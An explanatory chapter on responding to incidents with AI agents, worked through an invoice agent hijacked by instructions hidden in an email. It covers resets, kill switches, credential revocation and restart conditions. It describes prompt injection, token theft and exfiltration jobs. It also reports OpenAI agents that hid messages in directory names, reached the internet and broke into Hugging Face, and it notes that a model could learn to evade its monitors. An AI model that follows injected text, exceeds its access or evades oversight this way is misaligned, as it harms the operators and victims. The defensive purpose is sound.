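In the Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for incidents of this kind, software monitors new memory entries for unusual changes in meaning, duplication and other suspicious patterns. If an entry looks suspicious, it suspends access to that part of the memory and isolates the session. It then sends the response team a copy of the memory, the session's records and the suspected sequence of requests. Analysts compare the entry with earlier harmless ones. If they confirm the attack, they delete or relabel the bad entries, and they reset or retrain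 the agent if the attack affected its planning. The last step is to record the incident.

This order is sound for an uncertain alert because suspending part of the memory is easy to reverse, and deletion comes only after somebody has examined the evidence. Elsewhere, the framework lists "reset memory" among the first measures for containing an attack, but it also tells responders to make forensic copies beforehand.

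A related playbook for poisoned document collections is to remove the suspect item from the retrieval index, have people review it and then rebuild the index. Rebuilding matters because search systems often store a numerical representation of each document separately from the text, and correcting the text alone could leave the old representation in use.

The memory playbook goes straight from cleaning the memory to recording the incident. It has no step for blocking the original source or testing the repaired agent, although the framework's general advice includes trying to reproduce the attack. The invoice company should add both steps, because the email is still in the inbox.

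### Reading the same source again

A new session with the same task will probably open the same email. The company assumed earlier that the agent would follow the hidden instructions one time in four. If it restarts the agent three times without removing the email, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one new session will follow the instructions. A reset can therefore make the attack more likely to succeed by giving it more attempts.

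The company should withhold the email from every agent before restarting this one. It should do the same with other sources that agents read on a schedule, such as shared documents and web pages. After the Wikipedia edit described earlier, each new session fetched the same page and ended the same way.

Matsuoka warns that an ordinary rollback may reintroduce an attack that was already dormant in the checkpoint. If an earlier email had planted a note the previous month, the state saved after step 21 would not contain this email but would still contain that note. Before using a checkpoint, the company should search it for the same sender, account number and wording. The search won't find everything, so the company should also monitor the restarted agent more closely for a while.

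### Whether a reset is cheap

Resetting an agent looks cheap because computing costs so little. Suppose returning to step 21 means repeating 20 steps at a cost of $2, but would prevent another $1,000 in losses if the email were an attack. By the threshold rule, the company should go back whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.2%. The probability given the scanner's alert alone is 0.94%, so that alert would be enough to justify going back.

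But the agent may repeat actions as well as reasoning. After returning to step 21, it has no record of the message it sent at step 35 and may send it again. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that made a simulated bank transfer, returned to a checkpoint from before the transfer and continued. The agent made a second transfer in all 10 trials. In 10 trials without the return to a checkpoint, it made no duplicate transfers.

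The bank in this test had a safeguard that recognised repeated transfers by their reference number. Ordinary programs resend the same number when they retry, but the agent generated a new one each time. Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. They propose keeping a separate log of irreversible actions and checking it after every return to a checkpoint, though they haven't built this. The invoice company could set its payment system to refuse a second payment for the same supplier and invoice, whatever reference number the agent supplies.

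Restoring an agent's earlier state can also restore a permission that it has already used. In the same study, an agent regained a single-use approval from its saved state and used it to delete a second customer's data. The reuse succeeded in both attempts when the receiving service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service kept its own list of used approvals.

If resetting has a 5% chance of causing a duplicate payment or similar mistake costing $400, a false alert costs $22 instead of $2. The threshold for resetting rises to about 2.2%, and the scanner's alert alone no longer justifies it. Automatically resetting the roughly 680 harmless sessions that trigger alerts each month would cost about $15,000. An outsider who could trigger false alerts could raise that cost or time a reset to follow a payment.

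A reset can also delete the user's instructions, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a clerk tells the agent at step 12 not to pay a certain supplier until a dispute is over. Returning to step 21 keeps this instruction, but a new session starts without it, and the agent may pay the supplier. If the clerk gave the instruction at step 33, returning to step 21 deletes it too, even though it had nothing to do with the attack. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) warns that compressing a long context can also erode important instructions, and recommends keeping an unaltered copy of the original ones. The company should also keep the user's later instructions and add them back after any reset.

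Because a reset destroys evidence, the company should save the agent's state first. It should then give the restarted agent a short list of completed actions, such as "a message to this supplier was sent at 10:40". Software should write this list from its own records, because a list written by the agent could carry a prompt injection into the new session.

### When a reset is the right response

A reset makes sense when an attack is likely, the company has blocked the source, and repeating the work is safe. An agent that only reads and summarises documents can usually start again with little harm. A reset is also sensible when nobody can tell how far the email influenced the agent's reasoning, because checking 19 steps may take longer than repeating them.

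If the company gives each invoice its own session, a reset after a false alert loses only the work on one invoice, and an email about one supplier can't stay in the context and influence how the agent handles another. If the agent needs information from earlier sessions, software could supply approved supplier records instead of letting the agent write free-form notes.

A reset does much less to prevent overreach, since the same model will get the same task and invoice again. For example, if the agent attempts the change in 13 of 20 replays without the hostile email, the company should expect roughly a two-in-three chance of another attempt after a reset.

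*SafeHarness* rolls the agent back and reduces its privileges, then restores them gradually as the agent completes a run of safe steps, for example five. Reducing privileges could help with overreach, but five steps may be too few to show that restoring them is safe. The invoice agent took 19 steps to get from the email to the bank change, and an overreaching agent may also behave normally until it reaches the part of the task that causes the problem.

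Overreach does sometimes come from something in the session. A summary may have dropped the clerk's instruction, or the agent may have stored a wrong account number in memory. Restoring the instruction or deleting the number is then worthwhile, and the agent can usually keep the rest of its work.

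## Stopping the agent, withdrawing its access and repairing the damage

A reset changes what the invoice agent remembers, but the agent can still send email and use the payment system. If the alert at step 41 is probably true and the company can't tell what else the hostile email influenced, stopping the agent and taking away its access may be safer. The company still has to deal with what the agent has already done, such as the message it sent at step 35.

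### Six kinds of stop

People use the term "kill switch" for several different things. An operator can stop an agent in at least six ways, and each leaves something running.

| Stop | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause**: freeze the agent's programs | Further steps, until someone resumes them | Jobs at other services, other agents, valid credentials |
| **End the process** | The current run, along with its unsaved state | The same, and new runs of the same agent |
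| **Deny model output** | New decisions by the agent | Scripts and tool calls already under way |
| **Revoke credentials** | Access to the services that accept them | The agent itself, its other credentials, jobs a service has already accepted |
| **Cut network access** | Traffic to and from the agent's machine | Local programs, and anything running elsewhere |
| **Prevent relaunch** | New runs from a schedule or trigger | The current run |

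Suppose an attacker has hijacked the invoice agent and nobody notices until 10:50. By then the agent has saved the payment system's access token (a kind of temporary password) in a script. It has scheduled a nightly job on the company's server that emails the supplier list to an outside address. It has also handed ten invoices to a second agent that makes payments.

An employee ends the first agent's process. Two minutes later, the second agent pays one of the ten invoices. At 11:15 another supplier sends an email, and the company's software starts a new invoice agent with the same account, as it does for every new email. At 2 a.m. the server sends out the supplier list. Anyone who has the script can use the token until it expires.

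To prevent all this, the company would have to pause the second agent, turn off the trigger for new sessions, delete the nightly job and revoke the token. Revoking a token doesn't always work at once, because some services check only its signature and expiry time and keep accepting it until it expires. Others issue a longer-lived "refresh" token that can obtain new access tokens, and the company has to revoke that too.

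Participants in NIST's workshop called for more work on "authorization-scoped containment", according to ExecutiveGov. This means containing everything the agent has permission to reach. The company can do this quickly only if it already has a list of each agent's credentials, triggers, scheduled jobs and helpers.

### AWS's quarantine sequence

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* describes an automatic quarantine. The software first saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then attaches a deny-all policy to the agent's role, the identity the agent uses for AWS services. The role still exists, so investigators can examine it. Finally, the software sends a notification of the quarantine so that other workflows can stop relying on the agent.

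AWS warns against stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials, because someone could restart the agent with the same identity and permissions. It also warns that quarantining an agent before saving its state can destroy evidence, and that an agent may keep working for hours if a person has to start the quarantine.

As in the earlier example of the stolen supplier records, the company should pause the agent before saving its state. If it can't, it could reverse AWS's first two steps and revoke the agent's credentials before taking the snapshot. Unlike ending the process, revoking credentials doesn't erase the agent's context or program memory. The agent may add new text to its context when its requests are refused, but investigators can usually separate that from what came before. The snapshot software needs its own credentials, or the company will lock it out along with the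 agent.

The deny-all policy also covers only AWS services. If the invoice agent has a token from the company's bank, the company has to revoke that token at the bank.

AWS recommends starting the quarantine when an agent's behaviour departs far enough from its own normal pattern. The software might count a customer-support agent's outgoing emails or a coding agent's commands. The invoice company could count changes to bank details and messages to new addresses. AWS gives no false-positive rate for this approach. A busy month-end could also look abnormal, so the company would have to measure the rate before letting these counts trigger a quarantine.

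### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, works by denying model output. It covers the company's research, including training, evaluations and data processing. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), when a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room. OpenAI requires every job that involves agents to have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.

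Whenever a job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room and rejects the request if a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job. A job can use several models, and one engine can serve several jobs, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A stop therefore cuts the job off from every model without interrupting other jobs on the same engines.

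OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because many research teams write their own job code and change it often. A stop that relied on that code might fail because of a bug in one experiment. The models run on far fewer pieces of software, which the company can control centrally. It also searches continuously for engines started without Control Room, by accident or on purpose.

OpenAI's kill switch takes up to 35 seconds to work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as attributing the delay to a "caching layer". The system briefly reuses recent permissions to handle the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero, as Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026) also reports.

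An agent that takes a step every ten seconds could take three more steps in that time, and the nine-second database deletion described earlier would have finished. The limit also excludes the time spent deciding, which was the main delay in September.

If Control Room breaks down or someone disables it, the engines reject all requests until it is working again. Diario TI reports that this already applied to all research with frontier models in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. An attacker who took Control Room offline could halt OpenAI's research but couldn't use the outage to keep a stopped agent running.

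Control Room doesn't undo what the agent has done. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the job's code keeps running after the stop. A script that the agent started earlier could therefore keep copying files, and any credentials it holds would still work. Control Room also can't block output from other companies' models, such as the outside chatbot an OpenAI agent reached in September. A relaunched job will presumably receive a new identifier, so OpenAI needs a separate way to prevent relaunches. Leaving the code running does let investigators copy its working memory and files.

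The figures come from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company hasn't published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped or the number of stops that followed false alerts. Customer products run on separate infrastructure. OpenAI says it can also take down the models in those products quickly, but it gives no times.

### Commercial kill switches

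CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Nvidia have also developed kill switches, according to The Indian Express. A buyer can't tell from the term "kill switch" alone which of the six stops a product performs.

An administrator may need to take three steps to stop an agent, according to a page on the community site of ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, including agents. The first is to stop the agent's current run, but the agent may start again unless an administrator also deactivates its trigger. The third is to switch the agent's status to "off", which prevents any new run.

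A faster switch helps little if a person still has to decide to use it. Letting a monitor stop the agent would save more time, but the company would have to accept stops caused by false alerts.

A company can test a vendor's claim before relying on it. It could set up a harmless agent with a working token, a scheduled job and a second agent to help it, then press the switch and see what keeps running. AWS recommends testing containment every quarter, which would also catch later changes that break the switch.

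### What a broad stop interrupts

The wider a stop reaches, the more legitimate work it interrupts. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily halted the frontier-model jobs on its research cluster that could run code or reach outside networks, and reviewed them one by one. In mid-August, a substantial part of that work was still waiting to move to safer systems. OpenAI had good reason to stop so much after a real attack, but the same response to a false alert would have needlessly delayed a great deal of legitimate work.

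At a smaller company, how much to shut down often depends on who shares a credential. Suppose that revoking the invoice agent's credential, as well as ending its session, prevents another $2,000 in losses when an attack is real. If only that agent uses the credential, replacing it after a false alert costs $50, so revoking it is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds 2.4%. If a dozen agents and the payroll program share it, a false alert might cost $4,000, and the threshold rises to 67%. The two alerts on the email together give a probability of about 66%, which is slightly too low to justify revoking it. The company can avoid this problem by giving each agent its own credential.

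Stopping an agent can also leave a transaction half finished. If the company stops the agent after it marks an invoice as paid but before it sends the payment, the supplier doesn't get the money and nobody knows that the payment is missing. If the agent pays first and the company stops it before it records the payment, another agent may pay again. The payment software can prevent both errors by making the payment and the record succeed or fail together. Where the steps happen in different systems, the software should record the planned payment before starting, so that an employee can find unfinished payments later.

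Other programs may also be waiting for the agent. AWS recommends *circuit breakers*, which detect that an agent is unavailable and send the work elsewhere. At the invoice company, new invoices could go into a queue for a clerk. Without a circuit breaker, a program might keep retrying, or treat the missing answer as approval.

### Reversing actions and compensating for them

Suppose the company's software had allowed the change at step 41, so that the supplier's record now contains the attacker's account number. The company should put the old number back without changing any other field, and only if the record still contains the number the agent entered. Restoring the whole record from a backup would erase a new phone number that an employee had added since, and overwriting the account number without checking it could undo a correction that someone had already made.

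Nobody can reverse the message from step 35, because the supplier may have read it. The company can only compensate for it by sending a correction. If a payment has gone to the attacker, the company can ask the bank to recall the money, though the attacker may already have withdrawn it. After a data leak, it can replace exposed passwords and warn the people affected. Compensation can itself do harm when the alert was false. A supplier told to ignore a genuine payment notice will be confused and may trust the next message less.

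The company should first address the effects that are getting worse. Money can move through several accounts within hours, so the company should recall a payment before correcting the supplier record. But it has to correct the account number in that record before the next payment run, or it will pay the attacker again.

The agent may also have done things that nobody logged. The company can check every system that the agent's permissions allowed it to change. The bank statement will show any payments missing from the agent's log, and the mail server's records will show any missing emails. Searching by credential can find actions by a script that the agent left behind, which a search by session would miss. The company should also look for new accounts, forwarding rules and scheduled jobs, since these can keep an attacker's access open.

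Checking a sample isn't enough when only a few records have changed. If the agent altered 10 of 5,000 supplier records and an employee checks 500 at random, the employee has about a 35% chance of finding none of the ten. Software can compare all 5,000 with a copy from before step 22 and list every difference. The employee can then check that list against legitimate changes.

### AIR: an agent that repairs its own damage

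*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, ICML 2026) tests software that makes the agent carry out the repair itself. Developers write rules in a small language, and each rule has three main parts. The *trigger* names a tool, and the software considers the rule only after the agent has used that tool. The *check* describes an incident in ordinary English, such as the agent having copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. The *remediate* part gives the response, in this case deleting the copy and confirming that no other sensitive files remain exposed.

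After the agent uses the named tool, it reads the check, inspects its environment and recent steps, and decides whether an incident has occurred. If so, it follows the repair instructions with its own tools and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule, which AIR uses in later sessions to block similar plans before the agent acts on them.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents that used GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one worked in a simulated home, and one operated a web browser. The researchers gave the agents risky tasks from existing benchmarks and judged the outcomes by hand. Many tasks caused no incident because the agent refused or failed. The totals below add up the results for each type of risk.

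| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Later prevented by the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 scored | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Web browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The perfect repair score for the code agent covers only 7 of the 25 types of risk. Xiao and colleagues didn't score repairs for the other 18, which include posting a sensitive file online, because they considered the effects irreversible. Those 18 types produced 445 of the 567 incidents. AIR checks for harm after each action, so it can't save a file the agent has just deleted.

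The researchers also wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, and a company can't prepare as well for incidents it hasn't imagined. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead and nobody corrected them, detection ranged from 85% for the code agent to 96% in the simulated home. Some of these rules were too narrow, such as one that covered metal forks in microwaves but not other dangerous objects. Others called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

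AIR raised no false alerts on 50 safe tasks in the simulated home or on 35 in the browser. These samples are small, and the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 tasks for other reasons. With no false alerts in 50 tasks, the true rate could still be almost 6%, which would be far too high for an invoice agent if attacks are as rare as the company assumes.

Checking and repairing together took about 17 seconds for the code agent, 31 in the simulated home and 38 in the browser. On safe tasks, AIR increased the average running time by 44% in the home and 40% in the browser. Xiao and colleagues suggest using a simple filter to skip unnecessary checks, or having a smaller model check each step while the agent continues.

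Without the repair instructions, the agent had to work out its own repair. The success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the home and from 98% to 77% in the browser, and repairs took about 30% longer. (The success rates count only detected incidents, and the home figure comes from a slightly different count.) This is a good reason for the invoice company to write instructions for likely repairs in advance, even if it doesn't use AIR.

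The new rules also reduced incidents over three rounds, from 54 to 6 to none in 100 code tasks and from 67 to 5 to 2 in 100 home tasks. But the researchers repeated the same tasks in each round, so the test was easier than new situations would be. A test on new harmless tasks would show whether the rules also block legitimate work.

AIR's biggest security weakness is that it relies on the agent that caused the incident to detect and repair it. If the invoice agent is following an attacker's instructions, those instructions are still in its context when it checks whether anything is wrong. It might report that the account number is correct, or claim to have restored the old one without doing so. The agent also needs working credentials to make the repair, so the company can't follow AWS's advice to revoke them first.

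Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person. This wouldn't help if the hijacked agent reported that it was certain. For suspected attacks, the company should make repairs with ordinary software, or a separate agent that hasn't read the email, and give it permission only to undo specific changes. The company should then check the result in the supplier database instead of relying on that software's or agent's own report.

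A repair can also destroy evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the agent responds to a phishing email by deleting it from the inbox. The invoice company should move such an email to a place where investigators can examine it but agents can't read it.

AIR is better suited to handling overreach, because the agent has no attacker's instructions to follow. A coding agent that has copied a file to the wrong folder by mistake may be the quickest at finding and removing the copy.

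### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST published voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It lists ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. Companies that deploy such agents may also use them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order requires US agencies to use that term for AI.

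The central term is *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. Injected actions count as instructed, so if the hidden instructions caused the invoice agent to change bank details, that would be a cybersecurity incident instead. It could be a control incident if the agent made the change on its own initiative. At step 41 the company doesn't know the cause, so it can't use the definition to decide how to respond, but most of the practical advice applies in either case.

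The agencies advise operators to preserve whatever an investigation needs, including model weights, saved states, the agent's working environment and network logs. According to National Law Review, this includes actions that the software rejected. At the invoice company, that would cover the blocked bank change, which a log of completed actions would omit. The agencies also want people to verify important facts, and any AI that helps to come from a different model family. A related model might make the same mistake as the agent under investigation.

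NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to write shutdown policies before an incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that these policies should cover unintended activity by agents and monitors that fail or are tampered with. When an incident occurs, the software should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents. The operator should then revoke any credentials the agent accessed, including those it was never meant to have, rebuild compromised environments and remove any backdoors.

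In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the practices for neglecting identity logs and outside victims. Identity logs record which accounts and tokens people and programs used to gain access. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, a security vendor, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, these logs matter to a victim, who can't see the agent's reasoning and may see only a login with a valid token.

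The agencies tell operators to notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if that party wasn't the final target, and to set up a way for affected third parties to report incidents. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. But an outside company that discovers the intrusion first would have to investigate without the transcripts until the operator cooperates.

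Parnes has a stronger case on identity logs. The practices include revoking credentials and refer to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. But according to National Law Review, the layers that operators should monitor are the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, and logins aren't listed separately. For the invoice company, login records at the bank and mail provider could show that someone was still using the agent's token after the agent's process had ended.

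### Conditions for restarting

After an incident, the agencies advise operators to rebuild the agent from verified copies and fix any weakness it exploited. Before restarting it, the operator should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and the shutdown mechanism all work. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk, and the operator should record the decision.

The operator should also check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The invoice company can run the recorded request from step 41 through its new check and see whether the check blocks it. The company should also try variations, such as a different account number or a change split into two requests, because a check tuned to one recorded attack may miss similar ones.

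The agencies add that recovery from incidents during training shouldn't reinforce the unwanted behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, if developers reward a model whenever its monitor raises no alert, the model might learn to avoid detection rather than stop the unwanted behaviour.

When OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after its September pause, it cut the models off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The agent had reached the outside chatbot through a gap in the existing restrictions, so removing the connection was a more direct fix than adding another alert.

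AWS recommends requiring more than one person to approve a restart, to prevent someone from bringing an agent back too early. At the invoice company, a restart could require approval from both the clerk who needs invoices paid and a member of the security team. Before approving it, they should confirm that the company has withheld the email from every agent, issued new credentials, removed scheduled jobs and settled any unfinished payments. If the cause was overreach, they should also confirm that the agent can no longer edit bank details.

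## Choosing and ordering the responses

A response policy is a set of rules, written before any alert arrives, about which responses to use and in what order. Without one, the invoice company's staff would have to make these decisions at step 41, while an agent was still running.

### Four inputs and a default for each combination

The threshold rule already uses the probability that an alert is true and the harm at stake. Reversibility matters too. The company can let the agent's action happen and check it later if the action is easy to undo, and it can use a response on weaker evidence if that response is easy to undo.

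*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), a joint publication by six cyber agencies from five countries, recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that operators, not the agent, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. Its examples of such actions are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

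In the table below, an alert is *weak* if it justifies only minor responses, such as a warning, and *strong* if it also justifies pausing the agent. For the invoice company, the threshold between the two is a probability of about 3.2%. Harm is *large* if it could exceed an amount the company chooses, say $1,000. Responses that are hard to reverse include a reset, ending a process with unsaved work, and revoking a credential that several programs share.

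| Alert | Possible harm | Can the company undo the agent's action? | Default among easily reversed responses | Default for responses that are hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Small | Yes | Allow the action and log the alert | Don't use them |
| Weak | Small | No | Warn the agent, then allow the action | Don't use them |
| Weak | Large | Yes | Allow the action, keep the old state and review it the same day | Don't use them |
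| Weak | Large | No | Hold the action and ask a person | Wait for more evidence |
| Strong | Small | Yes | Refuse the action and suggest an alternative | Don't use them |
| Strong | Small | No | Refuse the action and remove the permission behind it | Ask a person first |
| Strong | Large | Yes | Refuse the action and pause the agent | Save the state, then ask a person |
| Strong | Large | No | Refuse the action, pause the agent and block its outgoing traffic | Save the state, then ask a person, unless harm is under way |

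These are starting points, and a company with good estimates of its own costs should use those instead. A reversible change can also become irreversible. For example, the company can restore a supplier's old account number at no cost until the next payment run, but after that it has to recover money sent to the wrong account. If nobody will review the change before the payment run, the software should treat it as irreversible.

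The six agencies would be stricter, since they want agents to stop by default and escalate to a person in uncertain situations. If the company treated every scanner alert as such a situation, it would stop about 680 harmless sessions a month. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and an agent that can change bank details hardly fits that description. The company would lose little by removing that permission, since a clerk has to phone the supplier about every change anyway.

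### Which order to follow

The company should hold a suspicious action before investigating it. At ten seconds a step, the invoice agent could take 90 more steps while an analyst spends 15 minutes on the alert. The exception is an action that would be more harmful to delay than to allow, such as recalling a fraudulent payment minutes before the bank's deadline.

The company should save the agent's state before resetting it, but most containment doesn't have to wait for the copy. The Coalition for Secure AI's incident framework calls for forensic copies before containment, which is too strict a rule while data is being stolen. Matsuoka would start with containment by revoking the credentials of agents and automated programs, blocking outgoing traffic, turning off automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only. These measures work even when nobody knows where the hostile instructions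 are, and none of them erases the agent's context. If the only way to stop ongoing harm is to kill the process, the company should kill it and accept the loss of evidence.

The company should revoke access before restarting the agent, or the new session will share its credentials with anyone who copied them from the old one. If someone is using a credential to steal data, revoking it comes first, even before the snapshot. If the payroll program uses the same credential, it may be better to have the supplier database refuse all changes from that account instead, until each program has its own credential.

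The company should also remove the source of the problem before the agent resumes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case where responders hadn't understood the source. On 5 July 2026, the security team opened an incident after agent activity crashed the server that agents used to install software packages. The team closed a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The rebuild also wiped the agents' message board. Another OpenAI team had noticed the board in May, but the people leading the response didn't know about it.

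By 8 July, agents had built a new board by encoding messages in directory names, and had found another way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face a few days later. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board during the attack were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents were still stuck on the same tasks after the server was rebuilt, so they had the same reasons to look for help. When overreach causes an incident, removing the source may mean changing the task.

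If nobody can find the source, the company can still resume the agent without the permissions that an attack would need. Matsuoka would restore network and messaging access in stages, after issuing new credentials and running trial tasks.

### The invoice case from first alert to resumption

Suppose the company has adopted this policy. At step 22, the scanner's alert has a 0.94% chance of being true. Reading the email counts as hard to undo because its text can influence every later step. The software therefore saves the session's text, holds the email and asks an employee to review it. The employee sees an ordinary invoice, misses the hidden instructions and releases the email. The software adds a warning and the agent continues. If reviewers approve 20% of attacks and 95% of harmless emails, the approval lowers the estimated probability of an attack to about 0.2%.

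At step 30, the agent writes its note. The software labels the email as the note's source and keeps the note from other sessions until this one ends. At step 35, the agent sends a routine reply to an address the company has used for years. The software allows it because the likely harm is small.

At step 41, the action check flags the change of bank details. The software holds the request, pauses the agent and runs the slower second check on the email. That check also raises an alert. If the errors are independent, the probability of an attack rises to about 29%, even without counting the attempted change. The software withholds the email from all other agents, copies the paused container, and looks for scheduled jobs or other agents still acting on this session's work, but finds none.

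A probability of 29% would also justify replacing the agent's own credential. But the agent is paused, and nothing suggests that anyone else has the credential, so waiting 15 minutes for a phone call adds little risk. A clerk calls the supplier on the number already on file and learns that the supplier hasn't changed banks. A security analyst finds the hidden text in the email.

The company now has an incident, so it searches other inboxes for the same email and moves every copy to a place that agents can't read. It revokes the agent's credential and issues a new one, deletes the note, and compares its supplier records with a copy from before step 22. Because the message from step 35 thanked the supplier for its "new account details", the company sends a correction.

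It then returns the agent to its state after step 21, adds back any later instructions from the clerk, and gives it a list of completed actions. Before the restart, it runs the recorded request from step 41 through the action check again, along with a few variations. The clerk and a member of the security team approve the restart, and the agent resumes without permission to edit bank details.

### The same alerts as a false alarm

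Suppose instead that the supplier really has changed banks, and its letter asks customers to "disregard all previous payment instructions". The letter sets off the scanner and the slower check, and the action check flags the change. Until the clerk and the analyst have finished, the company can't tell this case apart from the attack. The costs below are illustrative.

| Step | Cost when the alert is false | Could the company have avoided it? |
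|---|---|---|
| Save the text, review the email and add a warning | $13 | Only by accepting more risk from every such email |
| Hold the change and phone the supplier | $10 | No, it phones about every change |
| Withhold the email from other agents | $5 | Yes, but they might have read it meanwhile |
| Pause the agent for 30 minutes | $10 | Yes, but it might have tried another route |
| Copy the container | $4 | Yes |
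| Have an analyst read the email | $30 | No, since a genuine account number doesn't rule out hidden text |
| Replace the credential | $50 | Yes, by waiting for the call and the analyst |
| Return to step 21 and repeat the work | $22 | Yes, by waiting for the call and the analyst |

The steps above the last two rows add up to $72. Replacing the credential and going back to step 21 would have doubled that total. By waiting, the company can approve the change and let the agent resume where it paused.

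The company spends the $13 at step 22 on every scanner alert. With about 105 false alerts for each real one, that comes to roughly $1,400 per attack. It's still worth paying if the reviewers stop 80% of attacks that would cost $5,000 on average, but not if they approve nearly everything.

### How much to automate

People who favour automatic responses argue that staff respond too slowly. Obsidian Security's *Autonomous Remediation for AI Agents* (2026) calls a ticket waiting in an analyst's queue "a receipt" for damage already done. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a vendor's survey in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the impact within minutes. Obsidian and the vendor both sell monitoring or security products, but OpenAI's two and a half hours in September support their point.

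OpenAI wants to automate more, with the aim of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of the US Congress on 2 September that its engineers were building automated shutdown as part of a system whose responses vary with severity.

One objection to automatic stops is that they can cause outages. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security told IT Brew that shutting down a whole system over one agent is like closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault. He says most rogue agents are just stuck in a loop and wasting money. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, which runs safety evaluations, warned that monitors can become targets because the logs they interpret may contain hostile text. An outsider who can trigger an automatic stop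 can use it to interrupt work, as in the earlier cases of deliberate false alerts.

Monitors can also misinterpret a model's behavior. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is trying to do.

The two sides disagree less about narrow responses. Phipps accepts some stops without human approval, since his own product isolates and restarts single agents. Obsidian Security would automate only responses limited to one agent, credential, tool call or connection, and would have a person approve anything broader. It also requires automated responses to have a fixed rule, clear evidence and a named employee who owns the rule. A ban on changing bank details without a confirmed phone call meets those conditions, but a scanner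 flagging an email as suspicious does not.

Whether software should make broad stops on its own depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. A mistaken stop in OpenAI's research delays some experiments, while mistakenly blocking the credential shared with payroll could leave the invoice company's employees unpaid. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to automate stops that the invoice company should leave to a person.

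### Responses that expire

As a compromise, software could act at once but only for a limited time. It might pause the agent for an hour, after which the agent resumes unless a person extends the pause. A false alert at night would stop the agent's work for an hour instead of the whole night.

When a pause ends on a timer and nobody has investigated the alert, the alert is still as likely to be true as when the pause began. An agent that was probably hijacked at 6 p.m. is probably still hijacked at 7, because the same malicious email is in its context. An attacker who knows about the timer can send the email on a Friday evening and wait for the pause to end. The attacker can also trigger repeated pauses until staff extend or cancel them without checking.

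An expiry makes more sense when the cost of waiting rises. Under the earlier figures, a 29% probability easily justifies pausing the agent. If a payment deadline raises the cost of pausing a harmless agent from $20 to $2,000 an hour, the threshold rises to 77%, and 29% no longer justifies a full pause. The company could then switch to a narrower restriction, such as letting the agent pay existing accounts but not edit bank details or email strangers.

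If a hold on the bank change expires, the software should refuse the change rather than carry it out. Permissions can expire more safely, because forgetting to renew one leaves the agent with less access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend explicit expiry timers when agents delegate tasks or permissions, and short-lived credentials for powerful actions. But legitimate work stops if nobody renews them in time.

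### Writing the policy as a playbook

A *playbook* is a written sequence of steps for one kind of incident. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that each playbook state how to detect the incident, judge its severity, contain it and recover from it, and whom to tell. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) explains that responders need to rank alerts by severity so they can handle the most serious ones first, because alerts include false positives and vary widely in potential harm.

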